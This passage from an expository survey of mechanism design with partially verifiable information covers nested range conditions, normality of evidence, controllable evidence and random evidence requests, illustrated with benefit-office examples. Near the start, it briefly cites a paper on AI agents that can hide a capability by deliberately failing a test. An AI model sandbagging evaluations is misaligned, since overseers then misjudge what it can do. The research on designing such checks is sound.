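This structure appears in several applied models. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies settings with only positive evidence, where people can undersell a project but not oversell it because they can hide evidence but not fabricate it. In *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network* (2019), a buyer can claim any value for the goods and can leave out some of her followers, but she cannot add people who don't follow her. Both parts of her report satisfy the condition, and so does the whole report, because what she can say about her followers does not depend on what she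 says about the value.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same one-sided structure to AI agents, which can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose but cannot fake one they lack. The paper assumes that the ability to imitate is transitive and proves a revelation principle for agents that must report honestly and then act as the mechanism recommends.

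The bottom three rows all limit the size of a lie, so small lies can add up to one too large for anyone to tell in one step. The condition holds when a person can hide as many of her possessions as she likes, but fails when she can hide only one.

Suppose three claimants can walk 80, 130 and 180 metres, each can understate her distance by at most 50 metres, and all of them want the grant. The office wants to pay only the two who can walk 130 metres or less. A mechanism that relies on truthful reports fails because it has to pay anyone who reports 130, and the claimant who can walk 180 metres can report that. Paying only people who report 80 or less works, because the claimant who can walk 130 metres can report 80 and the one who can walk 180 metres can't.

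More generally, the office can set its cut-off 50 metres below the distance it has in mind and let everyone understate as much as they can. An honest mechanism cannot use such a cut-off. If it pays the claimant who can walk 80 metres, it must also pay the one who can walk 130 metres, because she would otherwise pose as the first. It must then pay the one who can walk 180 metres, who would otherwise pose as the second. If there were also claimants at 230 and 280 metres, it would have to pay them for the same reason.

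So the office does not benefit from the 50-metre limit if it insists on honesty. It can implement only what it could if people could understate their distances by any amount. The same happens whenever all types rank the outcomes the same way, because each type must do at least as well as the next one in the chain.

Whether a limit on the size of lies violates the condition depends on which types are possible. If no claimant has a maximum walking distance of 130 metres, the claimants at 80 and 180 metres cannot pose as each other, and the condition holds. If the principal learns that there may be people in between, her honest mechanism could stop working, even though the examiner is as strict as before.

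### How often does the condition hold?

Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, worked out what the condition means in economic terms and concluded that it "may be too restrictive", so they studied mechanisms that do not rely on honesty. Strausz accepts that the condition arises naturally in many settings, but credits Singh and Wittman with natural examples that violate it.

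Bull and Watson are more optimistic. In their model of evidence, the counterpart of the condition is *normality*, which means that every type has one piece of evidence that proves as much as all her evidence together. They argue that this is "commonly satisfied in reality". For example, it holds if people can present any combination of their documents, because each person can then present all of them at once, and anyone who can match the full set can match any part of it.

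Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of when θ can report θ′. When Bull and Watson translate evidence into reports, they let θ report θ′ only if she has all the evidence that θ′ has. She then has any evidence θ′ could use to pose as a third type, so she can pose as that type too, and the condition holds automatically.

The benefit office's reports do not work this way, because a mild claimant can copy a moderate claimant's honest answer but not her exaggeration.

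Bull and Watson's view therefore seems right when lies are limited by what people possess, but much less convincing when they are limited by what an examiner will believe. An examiner who overlooks small discrepancies and catches large ones creates the chains that violate the condition, and such checks are not unusual. Neither side counts real cases, so "too restrictive" and "commonly satisfied" are judgements about which examples are typical.

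The condition can also fail when the evidence consists of documents. Bull and Watson point out that someone may not have time to prove everything she could, as in a debate. A claimant with two letters may have time to show only one at a hearing, but need one to distinguish herself from some people and the other to distinguish herself from others.

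## What changes when reports are documents?

In Green and Laffont's model, a claimant who writes "severe" both makes a statement and passes a test. Bull and Watson separate the two. Their agent can say anything, which is cheap talk, and she also chooses evidence to show from a set that depends on her type.

### Words and evidence

E(θ) is the set of things that type θ can show. Each element is everything she hands over on one occasion, so it may be a bundle of documents or nothing. The principal chooses a set of messages and a function g, which assigns an outcome g(m, e) to each message m and piece of evidence e. Type θ then picks any message and any e in E(θ). Showing evidence costs her nothing, which Bull and Watson consider a good approximation when the real cost is small.

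In the rare-coin example, an archaeologist who has found the coin can show either the coin or nothing. Bull and Watson call his choice *inalienable*, because the principal can respond to what he shows but cannot make the choice for him. Suppose a court wants to take the coin from anyone who found one and leave everyone else alone. This fails because a finder would show nothing and keep his coin. The court has to offer finders a reward worth at least as much to them as the coin. Someone who hasn't found a coin cannot falsely claim the reward, because he has no coin to show.

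An agent's type can also include whether she happened to get a document. In another of Bull and Watson's examples, a person either did not invest, invested and has a document to prove it, or invested and has no proof. If everyone wants as much money as possible, the principal must treat all people without a document alike, so the whole reward for investing has to go to those who can prove it. If investing costs $10 and produces a document half the time, a person who cares only about her average gain needs a reward of at least $20 for showing the document to be willing to invest.

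With words and evidence separated, the agent can always tell the truth about her type. This is Bull and Watson's *weak revelation result*: if a social choice function f is implementable, some mechanism implements it by asking the agent for her type and for evidence, and she reports her type truthfully. To see why, suppose a mechanism g implements f when each type θ sends the message m(θ) and shows e(θ). The principal now asks for a type instead of a message, and she treats the answer θ′ as if it were m(θ′):

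g*(θ′, e) = g(m(θ′), e).

An agent who reports θ truthfully and shows e(θ) still gets f(θ). If she reports θ′ and shows some other e in E(θ), she gets g(m(θ′), e). She could have had that outcome under the old mechanism by sending m(θ′) and showing e, but f(θ) was at least as good for her, so she has no reason to lie now.

This proof needs no condition on which types can show which documents, because it replaces only the words, which every type can copy. But each type still shows whatever she showed before, and what she shows can change with the principal's goal.

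### Two letters and time for one

Bull and Watson's example has three types, X, Y and Z, and two documents, Q and R. Type X has only Q, type Z has only R, and type Y has both but can show only one. For example, Q could be a letter from a hospital and R a letter from a former employer, at a benefit hearing where every claimant wants the grant and has time to present only one letter.

If the office wants to pay X and Y and refuse Z, Y must show the hospital letter. If the office paid her for showing the employer's letter, Z could show the same letter, repeat whatever Y said, and get the grant too. If the office instead wants to pay Y and Z and refuse X, Y must show the employer's letter, because X could copy her if she showed the hospital letter.

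So no single letter can stand for "I am type Y" for every goal the office might have. The office can't pay Y alone just by deciding which letters to accept, because X can match one of Y's letters and Z can match the other. If a researcher simplified the example by giving Y her own report, called "Y", that the other two cannot send, the office would wrongly appear able to do this.

As in the 1986 model, everyone who is to get the grant needs a letter that no refused claimant can show. Four of the eight ways to divide the three types into paid and refused pass this test. The office can pay nobody, everybody, only X and Y, or only Y and Z.

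### Normality

Type Y has trouble because neither letter proves as much as the two together. Normality rules this out. A piece of evidence e in E(θ) is *maximal* for type θ if, for every type θ′,

e ∈ E(θ′) implies E(θ) ⊆ E(θ′).

A piece of evidence e that type θ can show is maximal for θ if every type that can show e can also show everything else that θ can show. Evidence is normal if every type has a maximal piece.

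Showing e proves only that the agent is one of the types who can show it. If she could show everything in E(θ), she would prove that she is one of the types who have all of it. When e is maximal, these two sets of types are the same, so showing e alone proves just as much.

Other economists arrived at the same condition in different ways. Lipman and Seppi called it *full reports* in 1995. Under their version, an agent can establish with one piece of evidence whatever she could establish by proving every fact she can prove. Forges and Koessler (2003), in *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types*, study players whose available reports depend on the facts. Bull and Watson describe the *minimal closure* condition as requiring that a type who can distinguish herself from each of several others can also distinguish herself from all of them at once. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz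 (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, treat normality, full reports and minimal closure as equivalent. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) describes normality as an idealisation in which agents face no time limit or other constraint on presenting all their evidence.

Ben-Porath and colleagues add a second kind of music to their piano example to show the effect of a time limit. A pianist may play only classical music, only blues, both, or neither, and she has time for one piece. A sonata proves that she plays classical music but not whether she also plays blues, and the reverse is true of a blues number. A pianist who plays both can therefore rule out the people who play only blues or the people who play only classical music, but not both groups. None of her possible performances is maximal, so normality fails. It would hold if she had time for two pieces.

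A time limit matters when different documents rule out different people, but it does no harm if the documents all prove the same thing. Suppose some claimants have both the hospital letter and the employer's letter, and everyone else has neither. Either letter then proves as much as the pair, so normality holds even if a claimant has time to show only one.

The timing of a disclosure can also serve as evidence. *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) studies an agent who privately learns when a breakthrough arrives and chooses when to disclose it. If she discloses on Friday, she proves only that it had arrived by Friday. Prompt disclosure is therefore her maximal evidence, and the principal can restrict attention to mechanisms in which she discloses at once.

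Normality can also hold when people can prove very little. An archaeologist without a coin can only show nothing, and that is his maximal evidence even though it proves nothing.

### Asking for the type and the best evidence

When evidence is normal, the principal can make the same request whatever her goal is. According to Bull and Watson's *strong revelation result*, every implementable social choice function can be implemented by a mechanism in which each type θ truthfully reports θ and shows its maximal evidence, e*(θ).

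The proof again starts from a mechanism g that implements f when each type θ sends m(θ) and shows e(θ). In the new mechanism, anyone who reports θ′ and shows e*(θ′) gets f(θ′). Anyone who reports θ′ and shows some other evidence e gets g(m(θ′), e), as in the proof of the weak result.

Suppose type θ considers reporting θ′ and showing e*(θ′). She can do this only if e*(θ′) is in E(θ). Because e*(θ′) is maximal, E(θ) then contains everything in E(θ′), including e(θ′). So under the old mechanism she could have sent m(θ′) and shown e(θ′) to get f(θ′), but her actual choice was at least as good for her. If she instead reports θ′ and shows other evidence, she gets an outcome she could also have had before. Either way, she gains nothing by departing from the truth.

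*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that normality makes the ability to mimic other types transitive, as the nested range condition does for restricted reports.

Ben-Porath and colleagues use the strong result to describe exactly what is implementable when evidence is normal. Two conditions must hold:

- Nobody gains by posing as a type whose maximal evidence she has: u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) whenever e*(θ′) ∈ E(θ).
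- The principal has a safe response to every piece of evidence e. This is an outcome or lottery q(e) with u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(q(e), θ) for every type θ that can show e.

The principal needs a safe response because an agent might hold back her best evidence and show something weaker. If e is the maximal evidence of some type, the principal can give that type's outcome, and the condition on imitation ensures that no other type gains by showing e. The difficulty arises only when the evidence is not maximal for any type.

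Bull and Watson give an example in which no safe response exists. In the benefit office setting, suppose drivers prefer an adapted car to monthly cash and non-drivers prefer the cash. To save money, the office wants to give each claimant the option she likes less. Drivers can show a driving licence, non-drivers can show a travel pass issued only to people without a licence, and anyone can show a birth certificate instead. Each claimant can therefore prove which group she belongs to, and the evidence is normal. But the office must also give something to a person who shows only a birth certificate. If it gives her the car, drivers will hide their licences, and if it gives her cash, non-drivers will hide their passes. If it holds a lottery between the two, both groups will hide their documents, because each claimant then has some chance of getting the option she prefers. If the office could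 refuse people who show only a birth certificate, and both groups disliked refusal enough, claimants would show their licences and passes.

Lotteries can provide a safe response in other cases. In an example from Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, each of three types can either prove her type or show nothing. There are three outcomes, each the favourite of one type. Every type's favourite is worth 3 to her, her second favourite 2 and her least favourite 0. The principal wants to give each type her second favourite. If the principal gives a fixed outcome to anyone who shows nothing, the type who likes that outcome best will hide her evidence to get it. If the principal instead picks one of the three at random, hiding is worth (3 + 2 + 0)/3 = 5/3 to every type. This is less than the 2 she gets by proving her type, so every type shows her evidence and the principal never has to hold the lottery.

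### Why the nested range condition asks for more

Under Bull and Watson's method of turning evidence into reports, the nested range condition corresponds to normality. But if the reports are given in advance, as in the 1986 model, and we treat each one as a piece of evidence, the condition is stronger than normality. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz restate it as requiring that the report named after each type be maximal for that type. Normality requires only that each type have some maximal report, whatever its name.

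Their example has three types:

| | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports she can send | θ₁, θ₂ | θ₁, θ₂ | θ₁, θ₃ |
| A report that is maximal for her | θ₂ | θ₂ | θ₃ |

The nested range condition fails because θ₃ can report θ₁ and θ₁ can report θ₂, but θ₃ cannot report θ₂. The last row shows that normality holds.

Suppose everyone wants a grant and the principal wants to pay θ₁ and θ₂ but not θ₃. If she relies on each type to report her own name, she must pay anyone who reports θ₁, and θ₃ will then report θ₁ too. She can pay the right types by paying only those who report θ₂, since θ₁ and θ₂ can both send that report and θ₃ can't. According to the labels, θ₁ is then lying, but Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz reply that calling the report θ₁ the truthful one "has no factual foundation", since it proves less about her than the report θ₂ does.

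Translating evidence into reports can also leave out some of the evidence. If each claimant in the car-or-cash example can report only the types whose maximal evidence she has, drivers can report only "driver" and non-drivers only "non-driver". Every goal then looks achievable, because the model omits the birth certificate. Bull and Watson show that if there is something every type can show, adding one report that everyone can send corrects the omission. That report stands for all the ways of not proving one's type.

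### When the agent can send everything she has

The original three-type benefit office violates normality as well as the nested range condition. Only a moderate claimant could send both of her possible reports, so sending both would prove that she is moderate. Neither report proves this alone, and the 1986 model allows each person to send only one.

Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, remove that limit. They prove an *extended revelation principle* for agents who can send any combination of the messages available to them. The principal asks the agent to state her type and then to send every message she can. An earlier version, *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs* (2000), defines a type by her preferences and the set M of messages she can send. Two people with the same preferences can therefore be different types, for instance if one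 cannot bring herself to lie.

An agent with messages M can pass for a type with messages M′ only if M′ ⊆ M. In that case, she could copy that type's behavior under any mechanism, so no design can prevent the imitation. Hence f is implementable exactly when no type gains from imitating a type whose messages are a subset of its own. The principal needs an outcome that is worst for every type, to assign to combinations of messages that no type should send.

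As Bull and Watson point out, this is a version of the strong revelation result, since evidence is always normal when people can send any combination of their messages.

At the benefit office, severe claimants can submit only the "severe" form, which moderate claimants can submit too. No other type's set of messages lies inside another's. If every claimant wants the grant, the office's only constraint is therefore that it must not pay severe claimants while refusing moderate ones. Six of the eight social choice functions meet this constraint, compared with five when each person could submit only one form. The additional function pays only moderate claimants, by requiring both forms.

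Deneckere and Severinov use the same reports but add a third outcome, a larger grant that everyone prefers to the ordinary one. Suppose the office wants to refuse mild claimants, give moderate claimants the larger grant and give severe claimants the ordinary one. If each claimant submits only one form, the office can't do this, because severe claimants can copy a moderate claimant who writes "severe" and mild claimants can copy one who writes "moderate". If claimants can submit several forms, the office can pay the larger grant to anyone who submits both "moderate" and "severe", pay the ordinary grant to anyone who submits only "severe", and refuse everyone else.

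If no type's messages are a subset of another's, no type can imitate another, and every social choice function is implementable. In the earlier example, claimants could understate their walking distance by up to half, so a claimant who can walk 90 metres can write any figure from 45 to 90. Only she can write both 45 and 90, because someone who can walk 80 metres cannot write 90 and someone who can walk 100 metres cannot write 45. The office could therefore learn every claimant's exact distance by asking for the lowest and highest figures the examiner would accept from her.

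An examiner would probably not accept both figures from the same person. The result assumes that sending one message doesn't make it harder to send another. This is natural for letters in a drawer, since showing one does not destroy the rest, but much less natural for contradictory claims. Deneckere and Severinov suggest that a person might make the claims on differently worded forms, or to separate departments that do not compare answers. They also find cases in which the best mechanism rewards people for contradicting themselves, and offer this as a possible justification for privacy laws. But an office that used such a mechanism would itself be requesting the contradictory forms, and its examiner would have to ignore what the contradiction reveals.

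### Asking for one document at random

At the hearing with time for only one letter, the office cannot ask type Y for both. It can still find out whether she has both by choosing which letter to ask for only after she has claimed to be type Y.

Ben-Porath and colleagues give the general procedure. The agent reports her type, the principal asks for a particular piece of evidence, the agent shows some evidence, and the principal decides. Anything implementable can be implemented this way, with the agent reporting truthfully and showing what the principal asks for. The principal may choose the request at random, and without normality this can achieve goals that a predictable request cannot.

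Suppose the office wants to give type Y a prize of $1 and give the other two nothing. It tosses a coin to decide which letter to request from anyone who claims to be Y. She gets $1 if she shows the requested letter and pays a fine of $10 if she doesn't. The real Y always wins the dollar. A claimant with only one letter would have the right one half the time, so a false claim is worth on average

½ × $1 − ½ × $10 = −$4.50.

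She is better off telling the truth and getting nothing. Type Y shows only one letter, but her willingness to face the draw proves that she has both. An audition panel could test a pianist who claims to play both classical music and blues in the same way, by tossing a coin to decide which she should play.

With the fine, the office can carry out a fifth division, which singles out Y, in addition to the four it already could. These are the same five it could carry out if claimants had time to show every letter they own.

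The office must hear the claim before it reveals which letter it will request. If it announced beforehand that it would ask for the hospital letter, X would claim to be Y. The payoff must also depend on which letter the office requested. After a claim to be Y, the office must award the prize for the hospital letter if the coin selects that letter, and impose a fine for it if the coin selects the employer's letter. If the hospital letter won the prize in both cases, X could claim to be Y and show it whatever the office requested.

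The fine in this example is larger than necessary, since with two letters $1 would be just enough to make a false claim unprofitable for someone who cares only about her average gain. But the necessary fine grows with the number of documents. Suppose a genuine claimant has K documents, an impostor has all but one of them, and the office asks for each with equal probability. The impostor fails one time in K, so the fine must be at least K − 1 times the prize, or nine times the prize for ten documents. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider large fines unnatural in many settings, even when no honest person pays them.

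Sometimes the risk of losing an ordinary benefit is enough to deter a false claim. In another example from Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, all types value the three outcomes at 0, 3 and 4. The principal wants to give 4 to the type with both documents and 3 to the others. If someone claims to have both, the principal asks for one of them, chosen with equal probability. Someone with only one document who makes this claim gets 4 if the principal asks for the one she has and 0 otherwise. She gets 2 on average, less than the 3 she gets for telling the truth.

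The method fails if an impostor has nothing to lose. Suppose the office can only grant or refuse, and it wants to pay only Y. Type X is refused if she tells the truth, so she loses nothing if she claims to be Y and is caught. To deter her, the office must never ask anyone who claims to be Y for the hospital letter. To deter Z, it must never ask for the employer's letter. But it has to ask for one of them, so it cannot pay only Y.

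Ben-Porath and colleagues credit Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) with first noticing that a random request can make all of an agent's evidence count, and they cite Carroll and Egorov's *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (2019) for a more general analysis of when such requests induce people to tell the truth. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show that when evidence is normal, the principal never gains by randomizing her request, because she can always ask for the maximal evidence. They also show that whenever evidence isn't normal, she does gain for some preferences and some goal.

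Deneckere and Severinov's 2008 paper similarly concludes that if agents cannot send every combination of messages but each can be punished with some outcome, the principal can do as well as possible by having them choose from menus and then asking for particular messages. Without such an outcome, a principal who faces several agents may achieve more by letting them reveal their evidence gradually. With a single agent, a contract requiring her to show the requested letter could supply the missing punishment, because a court would penalise her for failing to produce it.

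## Does the revelation principle really fail?

Strausz argues that the revelation principle fails in Green and Laffont's model only because they left the evidence out of the outcome. He finds that if the outcome includes what the agent must show, the principle holds for every message correspondence M, even without the nested range condition.

A direct mechanism that copies a rule should also copy the rule's duty to show evidence. For example, the office pays only claimants who show a letter from a hospital. If it instead asked "Do you have a letter?" and paid everyone who answered yes, people without letters would answer yes too, and asking for the truth would seem not to be enough. But the original rule offered a grant together with a duty to show a letter. If the direct mechanism offers the same package to anyone who answers yes, people without letters have no reason to lie.

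### Putting the evidence into the outcome

An *extended allocation* is a pair (x, e), where x is an outcome and e is the evidence that the agent must show. Strausz defines type θ's utility from the pair as

U(x, e, θ) = u(x, θ) if e is in E(θ), and u(x, θ) − C if it is not.

The penalty C is the difference between the highest and lowest utilities that any type gets from any outcome. This is large enough that nobody gains by choosing a pair whose evidence she lacks.

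The penalty comes from John Harsanyi, who founded the theory of games with private information in 1967. His theory gives every type of a player the same strategies. He argued that this loses no generality, because a strategy that a player cannot use is equivalent to one with a payoff so bad that she would never use it.

Harsanyi's device repairs the ordinary proof of the revelation principle. The proof broke down because type θ might be unable to do what type θ′ does in equilibrium. Now she can do it, at a cost of C if she lacks the evidence, and her own equilibrium choice is at least as good for her. Write e(θ) for the evidence that type θ shows in equilibrium. The usual incentive constraints then hold with U in place of u:

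U(f(θ), e(θ), θ) ≥ U(f(θ′), e(θ′), θ) for all θ and θ′.

The direct mechanism asks the agent to report her type, and she can report any type regardless of her true one. If she reports θ′, she must show e(θ′) and gets f(θ′).

In the original three-type example, the office wanted to pay moderate and severe claimants and refuse mild ones, and it succeeded only if moderate claimants wrote "severe". Strausz's version separates what a claimant says from the form she submits. Anyone who says she is mild gets a refusal and must submit the "mild" form. Anyone who says she is moderate or severe gets the grant and must submit the "severe" form. The utilities in the example run from 5 to 15, so C is 10:

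| True type | If she says "mild" | If she says "moderate" or "severe" |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Moderate | 5 − 10 = −5 | 10 |
| Severe | 10 − 10 = 0 | 15 |

Every type does best by naming her true type. A moderate claimant still submits the "severe" form, but the mechanism now asks her for it as evidence, and she reports her type honestly.

The same approach covers the cases where Green and Laffont's principal had too few messages or too many. She had too few when she wanted to pay moderate claimants by bank transfer and severe ones by cheque, because both groups had to write "severe". In the direct mechanism, saying "moderate" leads to a transfer and saying "severe" leads to a cheque, and both answers require the "severe" form. The spoken answer distinguishes the two groups, so she no longer needs an extra word on the form.

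The designer could not give each type the outcome it liked less, because she could not ban the report "moderate". The mechanism in the table already solves this problem. Neither of its two pairs includes the "moderate" form, so nobody can use it. To get the other outcome, a mild claimant would need the "severe" form and the others would need the "mild" form, but no claimant can submit the form they need.

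Strausz proves that these two repairs, adding messages that anyone can send and banning some reports, let a principal achieve everything that extended allocations achieve, using rules that only assign outcomes to messages. The principal can always do both in ordinary mechanism design, but banning a report is harder with evidence. Strausz regards this as the main conceptual difference between the two theories.

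In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux had already put evidence into the outcome to study full implementation, where the revelation principle does not help.

It also makes implementability easier to check. Because of the penalty, the constraints matter only for lies that the agent can back up:

u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) whenever e(θ′) is in E(θ).

For each type θ′, a researcher needs to find one piece of evidence in E(θ′) such that no type who has it prefers θ′'s outcome to her own. She can check each type separately, because the evidence she picks for θ′ affects only the lies in which another type poses as θ′. With thirty types and at most thirty reports for each, this takes no more than 30 × 30 × 29 = 26,100 comparisons. Under the 1986 definition, she might have had to try more than a billion mechanisms. However, this check covers a broader question, because it allows mechanisms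 to use words that any type can say and to ban some reports, both of which the 1986 definition excluded.

### Who decides what the agent shows

Strausz's direct mechanism specifies which form a claimant should submit and assumes that she can't submit a different one. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz examine this assumption using Myerson's 1982 framework for people who both hold private information and take actions. They treat showing evidence as an action instead of a message. In this framework, a researcher has to specify who controls each action.

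Evidence is *controllable* if a contract can bind the agent to show a particular piece, so that a court punishes her for showing anything else. Otherwise, the agent chooses what to show, and the principal still sees it and can respond to it.

With controllable evidence, the incentive constraints are the ones just given. Without control, a direct mechanism has an extra step. The agent reports a type, the principal recommends a piece of evidence, and the agent shows whatever she likes. The outcome g(θ′, e) depends on the type she reported and the evidence she showed. If she reports θ honestly and follows the recommendation, she gets f(θ). She must be willing to do both, so the constraints are

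u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(g(θ′, e), θ) for every θ′ and every e in E(θ).

Under a binding contract, a claimant who poses as θ′ must show exactly what θ′ would show. Without the contract, she can pose as θ′ and then show any evidence she has. The incentive constraints without the contract therefore include all those with it, so a principal can implement with the contract anything that can be implemented without it.

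If the mechanism doesn't use chance and there is only one agent, the recommendation is unnecessary, because the agent can work out from the rules what to show. Without the recommendation, the mechanism is the one already found by Bull and Watson and by Deneckere and Severinov, in which the agent states her type and shows evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz conclude that the earlier writers had assumed non-controllable evidence, mostly without saying so. Bull and Watson came closest to stating this assumption when they called the choice of what to show inalienable.

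Applied papers have used Myerson's framework in the same way. In *Screening for breakthroughs*, the agent reports that a breakthrough has arrived and the principal tells her when to hand over the proof. This follows from Myerson's result alone. The paper needs normality only to show that the principal loses nothing by asking for the proof immediately. *Score-based mechanisms* applies the framework to evidence that is costly to produce, whatever form the costs take.

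### A document that anyone can show

Control can determine whether a principal reaches her goal. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz study an example with the same structure as the office example, in which the office wants to give drivers cash and non-drivers an adapted car, although each group prefers the other option. Drivers can show a licence and non-drivers a travel pass, but both can instead show a birth certificate, which corresponds to the empty document e₀ in Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz's example.

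Without control, the office fails, because whatever it gives people who show only a birth certificate, even a lottery, at least one group will hide its better document.

With control, the office offers one contract that gives cash and requires a licence, and another that gives a car and requires a travel pass. A driver would like the car but cannot show the pass, so she takes the cash. A non-driver would like the cash but takes the car because he cannot show a licence. Neither contract accepts a birth certificate, so anyone who shows one is in breach.

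If the mechanism is deterministic, control helps the principal only by letting her rule out pieces of evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that a principal with control can implement f exactly when she could implement it without control after removing some pieces of evidence, as long as every type keeps at least one.

That last requirement makes the office's success fragile. Suppose some drivers have lost their licences and have only a birth certificate, and the office wants to give them cash too. Any contract they can fulfil must accept a birth certificate. Non-drivers can fulfil the same contract, so they sign it and get the cash they prefer, and control no longer helps the office.

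This case satisfies a general condition that Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz call *weakest evidence types*, which requires every piece of evidence to be maximal for some type. That is, for every document there must be some type whose evidence is all available to everyone who has that document. For the birth certificate, that type is the driver who has lost her licence.

To see why control then has no value, suppose a principal with control would ban some document. Without control, she can give anyone who shows it the outcome meant for the corresponding weakest type. This creates no new incentive to misreport, because anyone who has the document also has everything the weakest type has and could already have posed as that type under a binding contract.

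Normality requires every type to have a piece of evidence that is maximal for her, whereas this condition requires every piece of evidence to be maximal for some type. Neither implies the other. The example of drivers and non-drivers who all have their documents satisfies normality but not the new condition, because nobody has only a birth certificate. The example of the hospital letter and the employer's letter, when there is time for only one, satisfies the new condition but not normality. Each letter is maximal for the claimant who has nothing else, but the claimant with both letters has no maximal evidence.

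Both conditions hold for a kind of evidence that R. A. Dye introduced in 1985, which Ben-Porath and colleagues describe as very widely used in economics, finance and accounting. For every fact an agent might know, there is one type who can prove it completely and another who knows it but can prove nothing. The licence example becomes a case of Dye's evidence if some drivers have no licence to show and some non-drivers have no pass. Since people lose documents, this seems more realistic for most offices than assuming that everybody can always prove which group she belongs to.

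Control also has no value if some outcome is worst for every type. An office that can refuse claimants refuses anyone who shows only a birth certificate, so nobody does this, even though no contract forbids it. In the benefit office's other problems, every claimant prefers a grant to a refusal, so refusal is the worst outcome for every type.

If no outcome is worst for everyone, some arrangement of evidence always makes control valuable. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz construct one by attaching a document to each outcome that is worst for somebody, and giving that document to the types who like that outcome least. They also give everyone one shared document. A principal with control can then give every type its worst outcome by requiring the document attached to that outcome. Without control, the principal must attach some outcome to the shared document. That outcome isn't the worst for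 everyone, so at least one type can avoid its worst outcome by showing the shared document.

### Requests chosen by chance

Requesting one letter at random can reveal whether a claimant has two, even if she has time to show only one. When evidence is controllable, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz find that one way of randomising works for every goal. If the agent says she is θ′, the contract promises her the non-random outcome f(θ′) and requires one piece of evidence from E(θ′), chosen at random with equal probability.

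An agent who has all of θ′'s evidence can always meet the request. One who lacks any of it may fail, and if there are n pieces of evidence altogether, she fails with probability at least 1/n. A large enough penalty therefore deters everyone except the types who have everything that θ′ has. It is enough if failing is worse than the worst ordinary outcome by more than n − 1 times the difference between the best and the worst. The remaining constraints are

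u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) whenever E(θ′) ⊆ E(θ).

Deneckere and Severinov found these constraints for agents who can send every message they have, and any mechanism must satisfy all of them.

In the original three-type example, the office can therefore implement the same six functions as when claimants could submit several forms, although each claimant now submits only one.

The additional function pays only moderate claimants. Someone who says she is moderate signs a contract for the grant, and a coin toss then decides whether she must submit the "moderate" or the "severe" form. A real moderate claimant can submit either. A mild or severe claimant can submit only one of them, so she fails half the time. If she told the truth, she would be refused, which is worth 10 to her. If she lies, she gets a grant worth 15 half the time and some punishment worth v the other half. Lying doesn't pay as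 long as

(15 + v)/2 ≤ 10,

which means that v must be 5 or less. The office therefore needs a punishment that is worse than a refusal.

For this reason, the sixth function requires both control and chance. The number of functions the office can implement is:

| | Predictable requests | Random requests |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant chooses what to show | 5 | 5 |
| A contract binds her | 5 | 6 |

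Without a binding contract, the office can do nothing worse to a claimant who fails the request than refuse her, and mild and severe claimants expect a refusal anyway. Because refusal is the worst outcome for every type, control is worthless as long as requests are predictable. But refusal isn't bad enough to support a random request. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz make the same point with the two-letter evidence structure, where control matters even though every letter is maximal for some type and all types share the same worst outcome.

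When evidence is normal, random requests for evidence add nothing, and a principal with control has no other reason to randomize. Without control, she may still need a lottery to stop people from hiding their evidence. In the earlier example with outcomes worth 3, 2 and 0, a lottery over all three made showing nothing unattractive. A principal with control could do the same without a lottery by offering only contracts that require proof. A lottery is therefore only a partial substitute for control, because it fails in the example with drivers and non-drivers, where any lottery appeals to at least one group.

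If evidence is normal, and either every piece is maximal for someone or some outcome is worst for everyone, then neither control nor chance adds anything. A researcher can then assume whichever kind of evidence is easier to analyse. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz argue that many mechanism design settings naturally satisfy these conditions.

### The right to show nothing

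The obvious objection to controllable evidence is that people usually decide for themselves what to show. The archaeologist can hide his rare coin, and a contract can't present it to the court for him. Bull and Watson considered making disclosure part of the outcome, with a large penalty for disclosing a coin that one doesn't have. But to respect the archaeologist's freedom, they would have had to restrict the mechanisms again, so that disclosure depended only on what he did and he could always disclose nothing. They decided it was simpler to treat disclosure as his own action from the start.

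Strausz accepts that his mechanisms may be "too coercive for some practical environments" and gives the right to remain silent as an example. Like the birth certificate in the licence example, silence is an option that every defendant with this right can choose and no contract can forbid. To discourage silence, a court would have to impose an outcome that is bad for every type of defendant on anyone who stayed silent, and the right would mean little if the court could do that.

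The objection narrows the cases in which control is available, but it doesn't show that the revelation principle fails. In Myerson's framework, the principle also holds for evidence that the agent controls, as long as the mechanism gives her a reason to follow the recommendation. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz add that control is partly a political choice, because the law determines which contracts about evidence the courts will enforce.

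The penalty C also means something different in the two cases. When the agent controls her evidence, C only represents her inability to show what she doesn't have, and nobody ever has to impose it. When a contract controls the evidence, C is a punishment that a court must be able and willing to impose on people who break the contract. A legal limit on punishments can therefore reduce what control achieves, especially with random requests, where the necessary penalty grows with the number of documents.

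Once the assumptions about control and free speech are fixed, the papers agree on which functions a principal can implement. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz derive the mechanisms of Bull and Watson and of Deneckere and Severinov as special cases of their own. They trace Green and Laffont's negative result to the ban on saying anything beyond the report. Green and Laffont imposed that ban because they had in mind people who are unwilling to tell certain lies, and such people cannot say everything freely.

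The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as telling the truth. In Strausz's version of the three-type example, a moderate claimant says "moderate" and then submits a form that says "severe". If the form is only a test labelled "severe", she has said nothing false. But if it is a signed statement about her health, the office still depends on her signing something untrue, and redefining the outcome doesn't change that. A public office that cannot ask people to sign false statements still faces the problem Green and Laffont studied, and the nested range condition still identifies when it can rely on truthful statements without losing any outcome it could otherwise implement.

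## What does money add?

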